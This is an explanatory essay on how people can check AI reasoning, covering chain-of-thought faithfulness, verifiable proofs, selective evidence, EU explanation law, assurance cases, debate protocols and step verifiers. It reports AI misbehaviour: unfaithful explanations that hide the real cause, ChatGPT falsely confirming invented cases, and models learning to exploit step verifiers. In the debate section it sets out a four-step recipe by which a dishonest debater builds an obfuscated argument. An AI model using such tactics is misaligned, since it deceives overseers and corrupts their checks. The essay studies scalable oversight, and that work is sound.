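Nobody can read a large language model like a list of rules, so people who want its real reasons have to test what it writes. Barez and colleagues set four conditions for a faithful chain of thought. In their example, a model is asked for the perimeter of a right triangle whose shorter sides are 5 cm and 12 cm. It writes that the third side is the square root of 25 + 144, which is 13, then adds the three sides and answers 30.

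| Condition | What it requires | How the triangle answer could fail |
|---|---|---|
| **Causal relevance** | Each step affects the answer | A tester changes the third side to 20, and the model still answers 30 |
| **Causal dependence** | The answer comes from the stated reasoning | The question contains the false hint "5 + 12 + 13 = 32", and the model answers 32 without mentioning the hint |
| **Completeness** | The reasoning includes every critical cause | The model relies partly on a memorised answer for this triangle but describes only the calculation |
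| **Soundness** | The steps follow correct standards of reasoning | The model writes that the third side is 16, then adds 13 without comment |

Soundness doesn't quite belong with the other three conditions. Barez and colleagues first say that it isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but then call all four conditions jointly necessary. If a model adds 5, 12 and 13, gets 31 and writes down exactly that, its arithmetic is wrong but its report is faithful. Soundness is better understood as a test of whether the reasoning justifies the answer.

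The other three conditions do not concern whether the answer is right. Researchers have found language models violating each of them, at rates that vary with the model and the test. But a chain of thought that violated all three could still prove that the perimeter is 30 cm, and a schoolchild could check the proof without knowing anything about the model.

### An answer that anyone can check

In 1644 the French friar Marin Mersenne included 2^67 − 1 in a list of numbers that he claimed gave primes. In 1876 Édouard Lucas showed that it isn't prime, but his method didn't reveal what divides it. Frank Nelson Cole presented the factors in 1903:

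```
2^67 − 1  =  147,573,952,589,676,412,927
          =  193,707,721 × 761,838,257,287
```

Anyone can confirm this by multiplying. The last three digits are quick to check, since 721 × 287 = 206,927. Finding the factors is much harder. Trying every odd number in turn would take about 97 million divisions to reach the smaller one. But once the factors are written down, it doesn't matter how Cole found them or whether he was good at mathematics. The same two numbers would prove just as much if they came from an opaque model with a terrible record. Proofs that a computer can check extend this idea to much longer arguments.

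The multiplication proves only that 2^67 − 1 isn't prime. It doesn't prove that the two factors are prime, though they are, or guarantee that the next answer from the same source will be right.

For some diagnoses, an explanation can come close to proving the conclusion without reporting its cause. Suppose software suggests that a feverish traveller has malaria and directs the doctor to a slide of his blood, where she sees parasites in the red cells. The slide supports the diagnosis even if the software based it on the stamps in his passport. Barez and colleagues discuss a similar case, in which a model copies a correct diagnosis from similar patients in its training data and then justifies it with textbook medicine. They accept that the textbook reasons can help a doctor verify the diagnosis, but worry that she will trust the model too much.

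Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, recommends using models' explanations in this way. He argues that what a model writes about its own output is just more output, and that designers should present it as help with judging the answer, never as a report of how the model works. If software writes a spreadsheet formula, for example, the user mostly needs to know what the formula does, not how the network wrote it. Sarkar also claims that a model's explanation can't reflect the process behind its answer, even when the model produces both together. That seems too strong for a chain of thought, which comes before the answer and can influence it, but his advice to designers doesn't depend on that claim.

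The check has to involve something other than the model's own output. Sarkar recalls the New York lawyers who filed a brief citing court cases that ChatGPT had made up. They tried to verify the cases by asking ChatGPT whether they were real, and its reply was that they were real and that legal databases contained them. A search of one of those databases would have shown that the cases were not there.

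### True statements that mislead

The slide of blood is not quite as strong a proof as the multiplication, because further facts can weaken even excellent medical evidence, while none could make 2^67 − 1 prime. Where malaria is common, many people carry the parasites without being ill from them. If the patient grew up in such a place and has only just left, something else may be causing his fever. The doctor can therefore check everything the software shows her and still reach the wrong diagnosis because of something it left out.

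Suppose ten findings bear on whether a patient has a certain disease. Five of them each double the odds and the other five each halve them, so a doctor who started at 50% should still be at 50% after seeing all ten. If the software shows her only the five that raise the odds, she will put them at 32 to 1, or a probability of about 97%. Every statement she has read is true, so checking each one again won't correct her estimate.

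She would reason differently if she knew how the software chose the findings. If it looks for five favourable findings whatever the truth, and can nearly always find them, she learns almost nothing from seeing five. But examining the patient can't show her how the software chose them. The colleague who cares only about checkable reasons therefore needs part of what the other colleague demands. He can ignore how the software reached its diagnosis, but he needs to know how it picked the reasons it displayed.

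A hospital could reduce the problem by having someone else look for what is missing, as courts do when they let each side call its own expert. Sarkar suggests that a system could offer arguments for and against its answer, which is better than one side alone, but the same model would write both and might leave the same finding out of each. A stricter method is to fix the list of findings in advance and require the software to report all ten, whether or not they support its answer. That only works for diseases where doctors already know which findings matter.

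A complete proof avoids this difficulty because nothing left out of it could change the result, but few decisions about people come with one. Barez and colleagues warn that an unfaithful explanation can hide a systematic error even when the evidence for a particular diagnosis is overwhelming. For example, a doctor might confirm fifty of the copied diagnoses without learning that the model is likely to fail on a patient unlike any in its training data.

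### A good reason that played no part

A bank refuses a woman a loan and tells her that her debts are too high for her income. This is true, and a cautious lender might well refuse her for it. But the bank's model rejected her because of her postcode. The bank lent to 60 of 100 applicants from a richer district who had the same debts and income.

If the only question were whether she is likely to repay, her debts might justify the refusal. But she can also complain that the bank treated her differently from those 60 people, and her debts don't explain the difference, because theirs were the same. The stated reason is also a poor guide to what she should change, since she could spend two years paying off her debts, apply again from the same address and get the same result. The malaria patient has no comparable complaint if the software guessed from his passport, since he mainly wants to know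 what is wrong with him.

One popular remedy is a **counterfactual explanation**, which describes a small change to the application that would have reversed the decision. Rudin's example is a bank that tells an applicant she would have qualified with $1,000 less debt. The bank can test this claim by running the model again with the lower figure, so the explanation can accurately describe how the model behaves. Rudin still thinks such explanations are inadequate for high-stakes decisions, partly because the smallest change may differ from person to person, and partly because they don't help anyone consider circumstances outside the data.

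Counterfactuals can also be selective. Suppose another bank's model would have approved the loan if the applicant had either owed $1,000 less or lived two streets away. The bank could tell her about the debt but not the address. It would have named a real cause, and she could confirm it by paying off $1,000 and applying again, but the explanation would fail the condition of completeness.

### What European law asks for

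The Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) concerns such a refusal. A mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment rated her a poor risk. When she asked for the logic behind the assessment, Dun & Bradstreet sent her information that made her credit look very good and said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight. The Vienna court hearing the case saw clear signs that this account was untrue.

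The Court of Justice held that the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's data protection law, entitles her to an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to her data. If the real assessment differed from the one the firm showed her, the firm must explain the difference. The judges reasoned that people can't properly contest an automated decision unless they understand the reasons that led to it. Rudin complained in 2018 that nobody knew whether a GDPR explanation had to be accurate, complete or faithful to the model. The judgment resolves much of this, since a firm plainly can't comply by giving a respectable reason that played no part in the decision.

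The customer isn't entitled to every detail. According to the judgment, neither a complex formula nor a description of every step would be concise and intelligible enough. A national court might accept a counterfactual explanation, which describes how far different data would have changed the result. The bank that didn't mention the address should still lose, because the explanation must let people understand which of their personal data the system used.

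An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted the firm to give the woman it had scored its formula, her value for each factor, and a year's worth of scores calculated by the same rule, so that she could check its explanation. The Court of Justice didn't go that far. If a firm objects that the information contains trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the material to a regulator or court, which decides how much the person scored may see. Someone outside the firm can then compare the explanation with the real procedure.

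This right covers decisions that are fully automated and have legal or similarly serious effects. It wouldn't normally cover the ibuprofen warning, because the doctor considers it and decides for herself. Article 86 of the EU's AI Act also applies when a person makes the decision based on output from certain high-risk systems, as Agent Liability EU's *EU AI Act Article 86* explains. Leaseurope's *New application dates high risk AI system rules* confirms that systems for judging people's creditworthiness count as high-risk.

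Article 86 lets an affected person ask the organisation that used the system for a clear explanation of the system's role in the decision and the decision's main elements. The article doesn't repeat the court's phrase "principles actually applied". A bank might therefore argue that it complies by saying that a loan officer relied mainly on a credit score, without explaining how the model produced the score. The article also applies only where no other EU law already provides the same right.

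Article 86 appears to have applied since 2 August 2026, the date the Act originally set. An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, came into force six days before that date. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the amendment postponed Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, which now apply to systems like credit scoring from 2 December 2027. Article 86 is in Chapter IX and isn't among the eleven changes listed in *Digital Omnibus on AI*, an independent guide to the amendment. According to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the remaining provisions that the amendment didn't postpone apply from 2 August 2026.

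Article 86 may not be much use yet, because the postponed sections include the rules that classify a system as high-risk and the duty on developers to give banks the information they need to explain its output. A bank could argue that no system is legally high-risk until December 2027, so Article 86 has nothing to apply to. Until a court settles the point, a refused borrower has a stronger claim under the GDPR, provided that no loan officer had a real say in the decision.

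## How doubt about each step adds up

Someone who can check the reasons she is given will usually still be slightly unsure of each one. Suppose the doctor is 98% sure that the patient's kidneys work poorly, and 97%, 99% and 95% sure of the other three sub-conclusions in the ibuprofen tree. None of these doubts would bother her much on its own, but the warning depends on all four claims, so she needs to know how large the combined doubt is.

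### Adding and multiplying

An argument is **valid** if its conclusion can't be false while all its premises are true. The uncertainty of a claim, or the doubt about it, is the probability that it is false. In 1975 the philosophers Adams and Levine stated a simple theorem about valid arguments: the uncertainty of the conclusion is never greater than the sum of the uncertainties of the premises. The proof is short:

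```
1. If the conclusion is false, at least one premise is false. So
   P(conclusion false) ≤ P(at least one premise false).

2. The probability that at least one of several things happens
   is never more than the sum of their probabilities. So
   P(at least one premise false) ≤ P(premise 1 false)
                                   + P(premise 2 false) + ...

3. So P(conclusion false) ≤ the sum of the premises' doubts.
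```

The doubts about the four ibuprofen claims are 0.02, 0.03, 0.01 and 0.05, which add up to 0.11. If the four claims together guarantee that the warning is right, then it is at least 89% likely to be right.

Many people would instead multiply the four probabilities, which gives 0.894. This is the probability that all four claims are true if they are independent, meaning that the truth of some doesn't change the probability of the others. Adding the doubts doesn't require this assumption. Without it, the probability that all four claims are true could be anywhere from 0.89, if no two are ever false together, to 0.95, if the first three are false only when the fourth is false too. The warning could also be right for another reason, such as a stomach ulcer that ibuprofen might cause to bleed, so the probability that it is right is at least 0.89.

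The two methods give similar results for short arguments but not for long ones:

| Premises, each 99% likely | Minimum from adding doubts | Product, if independent |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.96 | 0.961 |
| 20 | 0.80 | 0.818 |
| 50 | 0.50 | 0.605 |
| 100 | 0 | 0.366 |

When the minimum is zero, the premises no longer guarantee the conclusion any probability, though it may still be true. The probability can actually be that low, as in a lottery where one of 1,000 tickets will win. Each ticket has a 99.9% chance of losing, but the 1,000 premises "ticket 1 will lose", "ticket 2 will lose" and so on imply that every ticket will lose, which is certainly false. Multiplying the probabilities gives this conclusion a probability of 37%, because it treats the tickets as independent when exactly one has to win. Adding the doubts gives a minimum of zero, which is correct.

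A language model can write a hundred steps almost as easily as four. A reader can be sure that a conclusion resting on 100 premises is at least 90% likely only if her doubt about each premise averages no more than one in a thousand, and few claims about a patient are that certain.

### A second argument for the weakest claim

The doctor is least sure that another painkiller would serve, so she has most to gain from a second argument for that claim. The argument in the tree is that guidelines list acetaminophen as an alternative and the record shows no reason to avoid it. The patient now tells her that he took acetaminophen for his back last year and it worked well. Suppose this second argument has a 10% chance of failing, independently of the first. The claim can be false only if both arguments fail, which has a probability of 0.05 × 0.10, or 0.005. Although the second argument is weaker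 than the first, it removes at least nine-tenths of her doubt about the claim, raising her confidence from 95% to at least 99.5%. The minimum for the whole warning rises from 0.89 to 0.935.

The second argument would have helped much less if she had read about the back pain in the same record. Say there is a 4% chance that a clerk copied the painkiller section from another patient's file, which would ruin both arguments. If the arguments still fail 5% and 10% of the time overall, and are otherwise independent, they fail together about 4.1% of the time. The second argument then raises her confidence only from 95% to 95.9%. If every error that spoils the first argument also spoils the second, the second adds nothing to her confidence.

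When a conclusion needs every premise, it therefore fails in fewer cases if the premises tend to be wrong together. Shared errors are harmful, however, when a second argument is meant to back up the first, because both can fail at once. Asking a language model for a second argument carries this risk, since whatever misled the model the first time may well mislead it again.

### True premises and a false conclusion

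This arithmetic assumes that the premises guarantee the conclusion, and in most practical arguments they don't. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* gives the example of someone who concludes that all swans are white because the first 1,000 she saw were white. Her doubts about those 1,000 premises may add up to zero, but her conclusion is still false, because there are black swans in Australia.

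The ibuprofen tree has a similar gap. Guidelines may list acetaminophen as an alternative, and the record may show no reason for this patient to avoid it. But he may have an allergy to it that isn't in the record because nobody asked him. The doctor could confirm both premises and still give him a drug that harms him.

She could make the step valid by adding the premise that the record would show any reason for the patient to avoid acetaminophen. Suppose she based her 95% for this branch on only the two stated premises, and thinks the new one is 90% likely. The minimum for the branch falls to 0.85, and the minimum for the whole warning falls from 0.89 to 0.79. The evidence hasn't changed, but she had been ignoring this doubt because it wasn't in the tree.

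Anyone can make an argument valid by adding the premise that nothing else is wrong with it. But to judge how likely that premise is, the doctor has to think of what else might be wrong with the argument.

### How safety engineers keep track of doubts

Engineers have the same problem when they must show that a reactor or an aircraft is safe. Many write an **assurance case**, a tree of claims about the system that ends in evidence such as test reports. In *Assurance 2.0*, Bloomfield and Rushby (2020) propose stricter rules for writing one. They want every step to be valid if at all possible. Engineers should write down any extra premise a step needs as a "side claim" and support it with its own evidence.

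In one example, engineers argue that their testing was sound because they tested the actual software, followed a sound procedure and could reliably tell whether each result was correct. The side claim is that nothing else could have made the tests misleading. If the engineers have no evidence for a side claim yet, they can write "something missing here" in its place, which keeps the gap visible until someone fills it.

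A **defeater** is a doubt that, if correct, would make part of the argument fail. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish two kinds. An undercutting defeater shows that the evidence is too weak to support the claim, while a rebutting defeater is evidence that the claim is false. If the doctor learned that her hospital never asks about painkiller allergies, that would undercut the argument from the patient's record. If she learned that the patient got a rash after his last dose of acetaminophen, that would rebut the claim that the drug was suitable for him.

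To find undercutting defeaters, engineers can ask how likely the evidence would be if the claim were false. One popular measure of the weight of evidence is:

```
P(evidence, if claim true) − P(evidence, if claim false)
---------------------------------------------------------
P(evidence, if claim true) + P(evidence, if claim false)
```

Say the record shows no allergy for 99% of patients who don't have one, but also for 40% of those who do. The result is (0.99 − 0.40) ÷ (0.99 + 0.40), or 0.42. If the hospital never asks about allergies, the record is blank for both groups and the result is zero. Bloomfield and Rushby don't usually recommend calculating this, because they think engineers learn enough by answering the question with "low", "medium" or "high".

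Asking whether an unreliable system could produce the same evidence can also expose a badly worded claim. Suppose an engineer says a system is reliable because it passed 10,000 tests. An unreliable system will also pass 10,000 tests eventually if its failures aren't counted. The engineer needs to claim that the system passed all 10,000 tests it was given.

Bloomfield and Rushby also suggest asking a second team to argue that the system is *not* safe. That team has the easier job, because it needs only one strong defeater. The engineers can stop when they have dealt with every doubt they know of and are sure that no credible doubt remains that would change the conclusion. They can leave minor doubts unresolved if they have examined them and decided to accept them.

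This is much better than checking only the stated premises, but it depends on how hard people look for objections. *Defeater Cards* (2026) warns that superficial defeaters can inflate confidence. A team could fill pages with objections that are easy to answer and never mention a serious one. The paper recommends recording why the team included each defeater, what it assumed and how much damage the defeater could do, especially for defeaters the team dismisses.

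Putting a number on the result is harder still. In 2020 Bloomfield and Rushby recommended multiplying confidence in the claims if the steps are valid and the claims are independent. In later papers they also added up the doubts, a more cautious method that works for claims that aren't independent. In *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments* (2025), they no longer recommend either method for general use, because both give a very low figure for the top claim of any large case and largely ignore how the argument fits together. For example, if testing and an analysis of the code each support the same claim in different ways, engineers should be more confident than if they had done only one. Multiplying lowers the figure instead, because it treats both as necessary when either could support the claim alone. In the new method, the formula for each step depends on why the engineers split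 the claim.

Even a good formula can't account for a defeater that nobody has thought of. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (2025), which applies Assurance 2.0 to advanced AI systems, notes that Bloomfield and Rushby themselves give little weight to the absolute figures for claims high in the tree and would use them only for comparisons.

### Flaws that nobody can find

People sometimes know that an argument has a defeater but can't find it. Barnes and Christiano described this problem in *Debate update* in 2020, after testing **debate**, a proposed method for supervising AI systems that know more than the people in charge of them. Two systems defend different answers to a question and challenge each other's claims. They narrow the dispute until a person can judge one small claim without understanding the rest. In the experiments, people played both the debaters and the judges,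 and many of the questions were about physics.

The researchers fixed several problems. For example, dishonest debaters made ambiguous statements and later picked whichever meaning suited them, so the new rules let the opponent question a saved copy of the debater that doesn't know how the debate has gone since. The researchers had no fix for what they call **obfuscated arguments**, which are long arguments for a conclusion that both debaters know is wrong, but in which neither can find the faulty step.

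The number 2^67 − 1, which Lucas proved isn't prime without finding its factors, shows how this can happen. A number that isn't prime must have a factor, other than 1, no larger than its square root, which here is about 12.1 billion. Suppose an opponent who insists that the number is prime divides the numbers from 2 up to that square root into 1,000 equal blocks and claims that each block contains no factor. Of these claims, 999 are true. Lucas would have known that at least one was false, but not which, and a judge who checked ten at random would have had a 99% chance of finding nothing wrong. As in the lottery, the conclusion is certainly false even though nearly every premise is true.

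A computer can now find the false claim in seconds, so Barnes and Christiano use a 617-digit number that is far too large to factor in practice. They admit that a judge could learn to reject this particular trick. The dishonest arguments about physics were harder to recognise, and debaters could construct them in a fairly general way:

1. Start with the answer you have to defend.
2. Find a related claim that is probably true if your answer is right, and has about an even chance of being true if it is wrong.
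3. Argue that this claim is true and that it supports your answer.
4. Repeat many times.

Either the answer is right or the debater has made many false claims that sound reasonable. If the judge does not reject them, the debater can use them to defend a false answer.

An honest debate can look almost the same to the judge as a dishonest one. In both, one debater says every step is very probably right, and the other says there must be a mistake somewhere. The judge can't simply reject long arguments that depend on every step, because honest arguments are often like that too. Some of the honest argument trees the researchers drew for comparison had about 30 claims with less than half the tree filled in. To favour the honest side on the final claims, a judge often needed to be at least 99% confident, which the researchers thought was probably unreasonable.

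This is a serious problem for anyone who wants every decision to come with reasons a layperson can check. According to Barnes and Christiano, experts can be justified in being 90% confident much more often than they can show a layperson why in a step-by-step argument. Like the nurses who recognised infections in newborn babies, experts may rely on concepts they learned to trust through experience. An argument that avoids those concepts can be so long and unfamiliar that even the expert couldn't spot a mistake in it.

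Barnes and Christiano conclude that a judge may be able to trust a large argument only if random checks would expose a problem. An argument could meet this condition by being short enough for a random search to find a single flaw, or robust enough that only many flaws would make it wrong.

### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, developed the idea of robust arguments into a new set of rules. In earlier versions of debate, the honest side had to find the flaw. Under the new rules it only has to estimate sensibly where a flaw might be:

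1. One AI system, the prover, gives an answer and splits the case for it into a few smaller claims.
2. A second system, the estimator, says how likely these claims are to be true, both separately and in combination.
3. The prover picks one claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low.
4. The prover splits that claim in turn, and they continue until they reach a claim that a person can judge.

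The prover gains points for exposing an error in the estimator's probabilities and loses points if she gets the error's direction wrong. She also receives an initial reward that depends on how closely the estimator agrees with her answer.

Suppose she claims that a number is prime. She splits the possible factors into ten blocks and claims of each block that it contains no factor, but one of them does. The estimator can reply that exactly one of her ten claims is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. This gives each claim a probability of 90% and her conclusion a probability of zero. If she picks a claim at random and says that 90% is too low, she gains 0.1 points nine times out of ten and loses 0.9 points the tenth time, for an average gain of zero. She can expect to gain only if she knows something about where the factor is.

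A dishonest estimator could use the same tactic against a good argument by spreading small doubts over all its claims. Honest provers are therefore safe only if they can find a **stable** argument. An argument is ρ-stable if errors of at most ε in the probabilities of the smaller claims cause an error of at most ρ × ε in the probability of the conclusion.

By Adams and Levine's theorem, the doubts add up in an argument that needs all its premises, so ρ is 4 with four premises and 100 with 100. But some arguments with many premises are much more stable. In one of the researchers' examples, two-thirds of the studies on a drug find that it works, and the conclusion is only that most of them do. If 60 out of 90 studies are favourable, at least 15 of the 60 would have to be wrong to overturn the conclusion. Suppose each has a 1% chance of being wrong. On average 0.6 of them will be wrong, and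 the probability that 15 or more are wrong can't exceed 0.6 ÷ 15, or 4%. So ρ is again 4, and it would still be 4 with 6,000 favourable studies out of 9,000.

The 4% limit holds even if the studies share a source of error. But a shared source of error is also a reason to doubt the 1% figure. If the drug's manufacturer paid for all 60 studies, each one might be much more likely to be wrong.

### What the theorem proves

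Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove two things about the prover's average reward. If she has a stable argument and can correctly answer every question that comes up, she can earn at least a certain amount, whatever the estimator does. If she gives wrong answers, there is an estimator that can hold her below that amount. Leaving aside a small chance that her argument isn't stable or she can't answer a question, the limits after d rounds of splitting are:

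```
Honest prover:                   at least  1 / ρ^(d+1)
Prover who is right in a
fraction c of cases:             at most   c / ρ^(d+1)  +  η
```

The estimator can make η as small as anyone likes, but a smaller η takes more computation. With ρ = 4 and three rounds, an honest prover can earn at least 1/256, or about 0.0039. A prover who is right 80% of the time can earn at most about 0.0031, plus η. Training that rewards the prover should therefore favour correct answers, but it would have to detect a difference of less than 0.001 points.

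The second limit applies even if the argument isn't stable, so a dishonest prover gains nothing by using a fragile argument. But honest provers can't use fragile arguments either. A proof that fails if any one of its 100 steps is wrong could be correct and still lose. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest leaving mathematical proofs to software that can check them, and using debate for claims that rest on a lot of uncertain evidence.

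The theorem shows that a suitable estimator exists but gives no practical way to build one. Nobody could run the researchers' procedure for constructing it, because each step needs the correct answers. They describe the estimator as needing about as much computation as the prover, which is true only if the prover splits each claim into a few parts. Their estimate of the computation contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of parts. The factor is about 4,000 for four parts and about a billion for ten.

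The first version of the paper also had an error in its main theorem, because of how it defined stability. The July 2026 version corrects the definition, and the account above follows that version.

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, October 2026), by some of the same researchers, describes a simpler method that doesn't need the estimator. The first debater says which of her smaller claims are true. If her opponent shows that the argument is too sensitive to small errors, she loses. Otherwise he picks one claim at random, with probabilities he calculates from the structure of the argument, and the debate continues with that claim. In the example of the 90 studies, if her conclusion is false, at least 15 of the 60 studies she relies on must be wrong, so he has at least a one in four chance of picking one of those. If every round is like this, three rounds give him at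 least a 1 in 64 chance of exposing her. If they repeat the debate 300 times, the chance that she escapes every time is less than 1%. This guarantee holds for each question separately, whereas the earlier one held only on average.

Li and colleagues also prove that no method can do much better when asking a person is the only way to find out whether a final claim is true. If a conclusion needs all of 100 separate premises, a checker who wants to be right at least 90% of the time must ask about at least 80 of them. A checker who already knew which kinds of steps tend to fail might need to ask about fewer.

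Neither paper reports an experiment. Li and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which other forms of debate helped some weaker language models judge other models' answers more accurately. No published experiment appears to have tested prover-estimator debate or its successor with real models, so it isn't known how often a model could find a stable argument for a medical or legal decision.

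## How well steps can be checked in practice

Every method for controlling doubt along a chain depends on judging individual steps correctly. A doctor can do this for four claims about ibuprofen, but nobody has time to check every line a language model writes in a day. Developers have therefore trained other models to judge steps, written programs to check them and, in mathematics, translated whole arguments into a form a computer can verify.

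### Training a model to judge steps

Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, gave a language model mathematics problems for schoolchildren and asked people to mark the first major mistake in each solution. A major mistake was a step that contained an incorrect statement, or that somebody would have to undo to reach the right answer. Every step before it counted as correct and the rest as incorrect. A second model learned from 9,856 of these labels to predict after each step whether the solution was correct so far.

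Such a model is a **step verifier**, or process reward model. An outcome verifier learns only from whether the final answer was right.

The two kinds of feedback produced about the same number of right answers, but the quality of the reasoning differed. Models rewarded directly for right answers made a mistake in at least 12.4% of the solutions that reached the right answer. The best method based on step labels reduced this to 3.8%. Unexpectedly, outcome verifiers also learned to recognise bad steps, and using one to reward a model, instead of rewarding right answers directly, lowered the rate to 5.5%.

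These percentages average the judgments of people who often disagreed. The 12.4% falls to 2.1% if a mistake counts only when both raters found it, and rises to 22.8% if it counts when either did. The problems were for schoolchildren, so people will probably disagree more about the steps in a medical or legal argument.

Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023), in *Let’s Verify Step by Step*, used harder problems and far more labels: 800,000, on 75,000 solutions. They mostly showed people solutions that the current verifier rated highly but whose answers were wrong, because it must have missed a mistake in each. They then had a model write 1,860 solutions to every test problem. The verifier estimated the probability that each step was correct and multiplied these to get a score, as in this invented example:

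| | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solution A | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.94 |
| Solution B | 0.99 | 0.40 | 0.99 | 0.39 |

The system would submit solution A, and anyone reading B could see that step 2 was the suspect one. Selecting solutions this way gave the right answer to 78.2% of 500 test problems, compared with 72.4% using an outcome verifier and 69.6% taking the most common answer.

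The first two figures aren't a fair comparison, because the two verifiers learned from different solutions. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which both learned from the same solutions, and the step verifier still did better. But they graded the selected solutions only on their final answers, so the results show that judging steps helps to pick right answers and give less evidence about how often the verifier found the faulty step.

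### Finding the faulty step

*ProcessBench* (Zheng and colleagues, 2024) tests whether a verifier can find the first mistake in a solution, if there is one. It contains 3,400 solutions in which experts marked that step. According to the summary of the results in *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025), existing step verifiers typically failed on problems harder than those in the two standard collections, and did worse than language models simply prompted to criticise each step.

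One likely reason is the quality of the labels. Paying experts to label steps is expensive, and *MM-PRM* (2025) describes a popular substitute. A program has a model complete an unfinished solution several times and counts how often the model reaches the known answer. If seven of eight attempts succeed after step 2 but only one of eight after step 3, step 3 is probably wrong. But the count only measures how promising a step is, so it can mislabel steps. The model might recover from a mistake, or a correct step might lead to a calculation that the model can't finish.

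In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found that verifiers trained on such counts were worse at locating mistakes than those trained on labels from people or a strong model. They also checked solutions that had reached the right answer. Faulty reasoning was rare in solutions to the easiest set of problems but appeared in over 40% of solutions to the hardest set, so a right answer to a hard problem is weak evidence that the steps are sound.

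A step verifier may get worse once developers use it for training. *VeriGate* (2026) warns that a model rewarded for high step scores can learn to exploit the verifier's systematic errors without reasoning any better. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that a learned verifier is as opaque as the model it judges, and prefers programmed checks. In the ibuprofen tree, a program can confirm that 28 is below 30 whatever the model writes, but nobody has a program that decides whether another painkiller would work.

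*DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao et al., 2025) describes how DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained a model to criticise its own proofs. A verifier reads a complete proof, lists its problems and gives it a mark of 1, 0.5 or 0. A further check tests whether the listed problems exist, because a verifier could otherwise give the right mark for invented reasons. The model that writes the proofs must also assess them. Its reward depends on the quality of the proof and the accuracy of the assessment, so claiming that a flawed proof is complete lowers its reward.

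With a lot of computing time, DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a university mathematics competition in which the best human score was 90. DeepSeek reported these results itself. A few days later it released DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale, which used the same data and reward method.

Research mathematics was harder to check. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (February 2026) presented attempts at ten research-level problems and described correctness as "hard to establish without expert review". Scientific American, reporting on the same challenge, said experts soon questioned solutions that had looked credible at first and would need days to vet them properly.

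### Splitting an answer into claims

A mathematics problem usually states everything a solver needs to assume, but a biography or a medical answer depends on facts about the world that somebody has to look up. A common way to check such an answer is to split it into **atomic claims**, short statements that each contain one piece of information, and compare each claim with a source.

In *FActScore*, Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023) split biographies written by language models into single claims and checked each one. "Marie Curie was a physicist born in Warsaw", for example, contains one claim about her profession and another about her birthplace. People compared the claims with Wikipedia, which supported 58% of those made by ChatGPT. The researchers also built an automated version that retrieves passages from Wikipedia and asks a language model whether they support each claim. Its estimates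 of the overall scores were within two percentage points of people's. Its verdicts on individual claims can be less accurate than that suggests, because wrongly accepted and wrongly rejected claims cancel out in the total.

The score has nothing to say about omissions. A biography could get full marks without mentioning that its subject went to prison for fraud.

Splitting can also destroy the claim that matters most. Suppose the hospital's software writes: "The patient stopped taking his diuretic before he started ibuprofen." A program splits this into two claims and looks them up:

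```
The patient stopped taking his diuretic.   Supported: stopped 20 May.
The patient started ibuprofen.             Supported: started 3 May.
```

Both claims are true, so the sentence passes the check. But the patient took the two drugs together for 17 days, which contradicts the sentence. The check misses the error because splitting the sentence into two claims removed the word "before". A program could keep the order as a third claim, but it would first have to detect that the order matters.

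*Decomposition Dilemmas* (Hu, Long and Wang, 2024) found that splitting claims into simpler ones sometimes improves fact-checking and sometimes makes it worse, because there is a trade-off between the accuracy gained by checking simpler claims and the errors introduced by splitting them.

Splitting can do harm even when every claim keeps its context. Suppose a checker catches 90% of false claims but also rejects 4% of true ones. If an answer contains ten true claims, it will pass all ten only about two-thirds of the time. If one claim is false, the checker will reject the answer 93% of the time. Compare this with a checker that reads each answer whole, rejects 15% of the correct ones and catches 60% of those with a false claim:

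| Share of answers with a false claim | Wrong verdicts when split | Wrong verdicts when read whole |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 31% | 18% |
| 50% | 20% | 28% |

In this invented case, splitting helps when half the answers are wrong but does harm when most are right. A hospital might still accept the extra false alarms if a missed mistake could lead to a patient losing a kidney. But if the checker rejects correct advice a third of the time, doctors may start to ignore it.

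### From the claims to the conclusion

A conclusion may not follow from the claims that support it, even when all of them are true. *Explaining Answers with Entailment Trees* (Dalvi, Jansen and colleagues, 2021) collected 1,840 trees for school science questions. Each tree starts from simple facts, combines them into intermediate conclusions and ends with the answer, much like the tree for ibuprofen. A step is acceptable if a reader would agree that its conclusion follows from the statements below it. When a language model received exactly the facts it needed, it assembled 35% of the trees perfectly. Current models are far more capable than that 2021 model, but the task shows that a model with the right facts must still combine them correctly.

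*Reasoning with Natural Language Explanations* (Valentino and Freitas, 2024) describes attempts to divide the work between a language model, which supplies the explanation, and a theorem prover, a program that applies the rules of logic to check whether the explanation is valid.

*VeriCoT* (Feng, Weir and colleagues, 2025) translates each step in a chain of thought into formal logic, and a program tests whether the step follows from what came before. If it doesn't, the system looks for a missing premise in the source document, in earlier steps or in common knowledge. For example, if a chain went from "the filtration rate is 28" to "this is stage 4 or 5 kidney disease", the program would reject the step until the system added the premise that a rate below 30 means stage 4 or 5. A doctor could then see that premise and disagree with it. In tests on logic puzzles, legal questions and biomedical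 questions, chains that passed were more likely to end in a correct answer.

The logic program can be trusted to apply its rules, but a language model still translates the argument and proposes the premises. If the model translates "may harm the kidneys" as "harms the kidneys", the program will correctly apply its rules to an argument that differs from the original.

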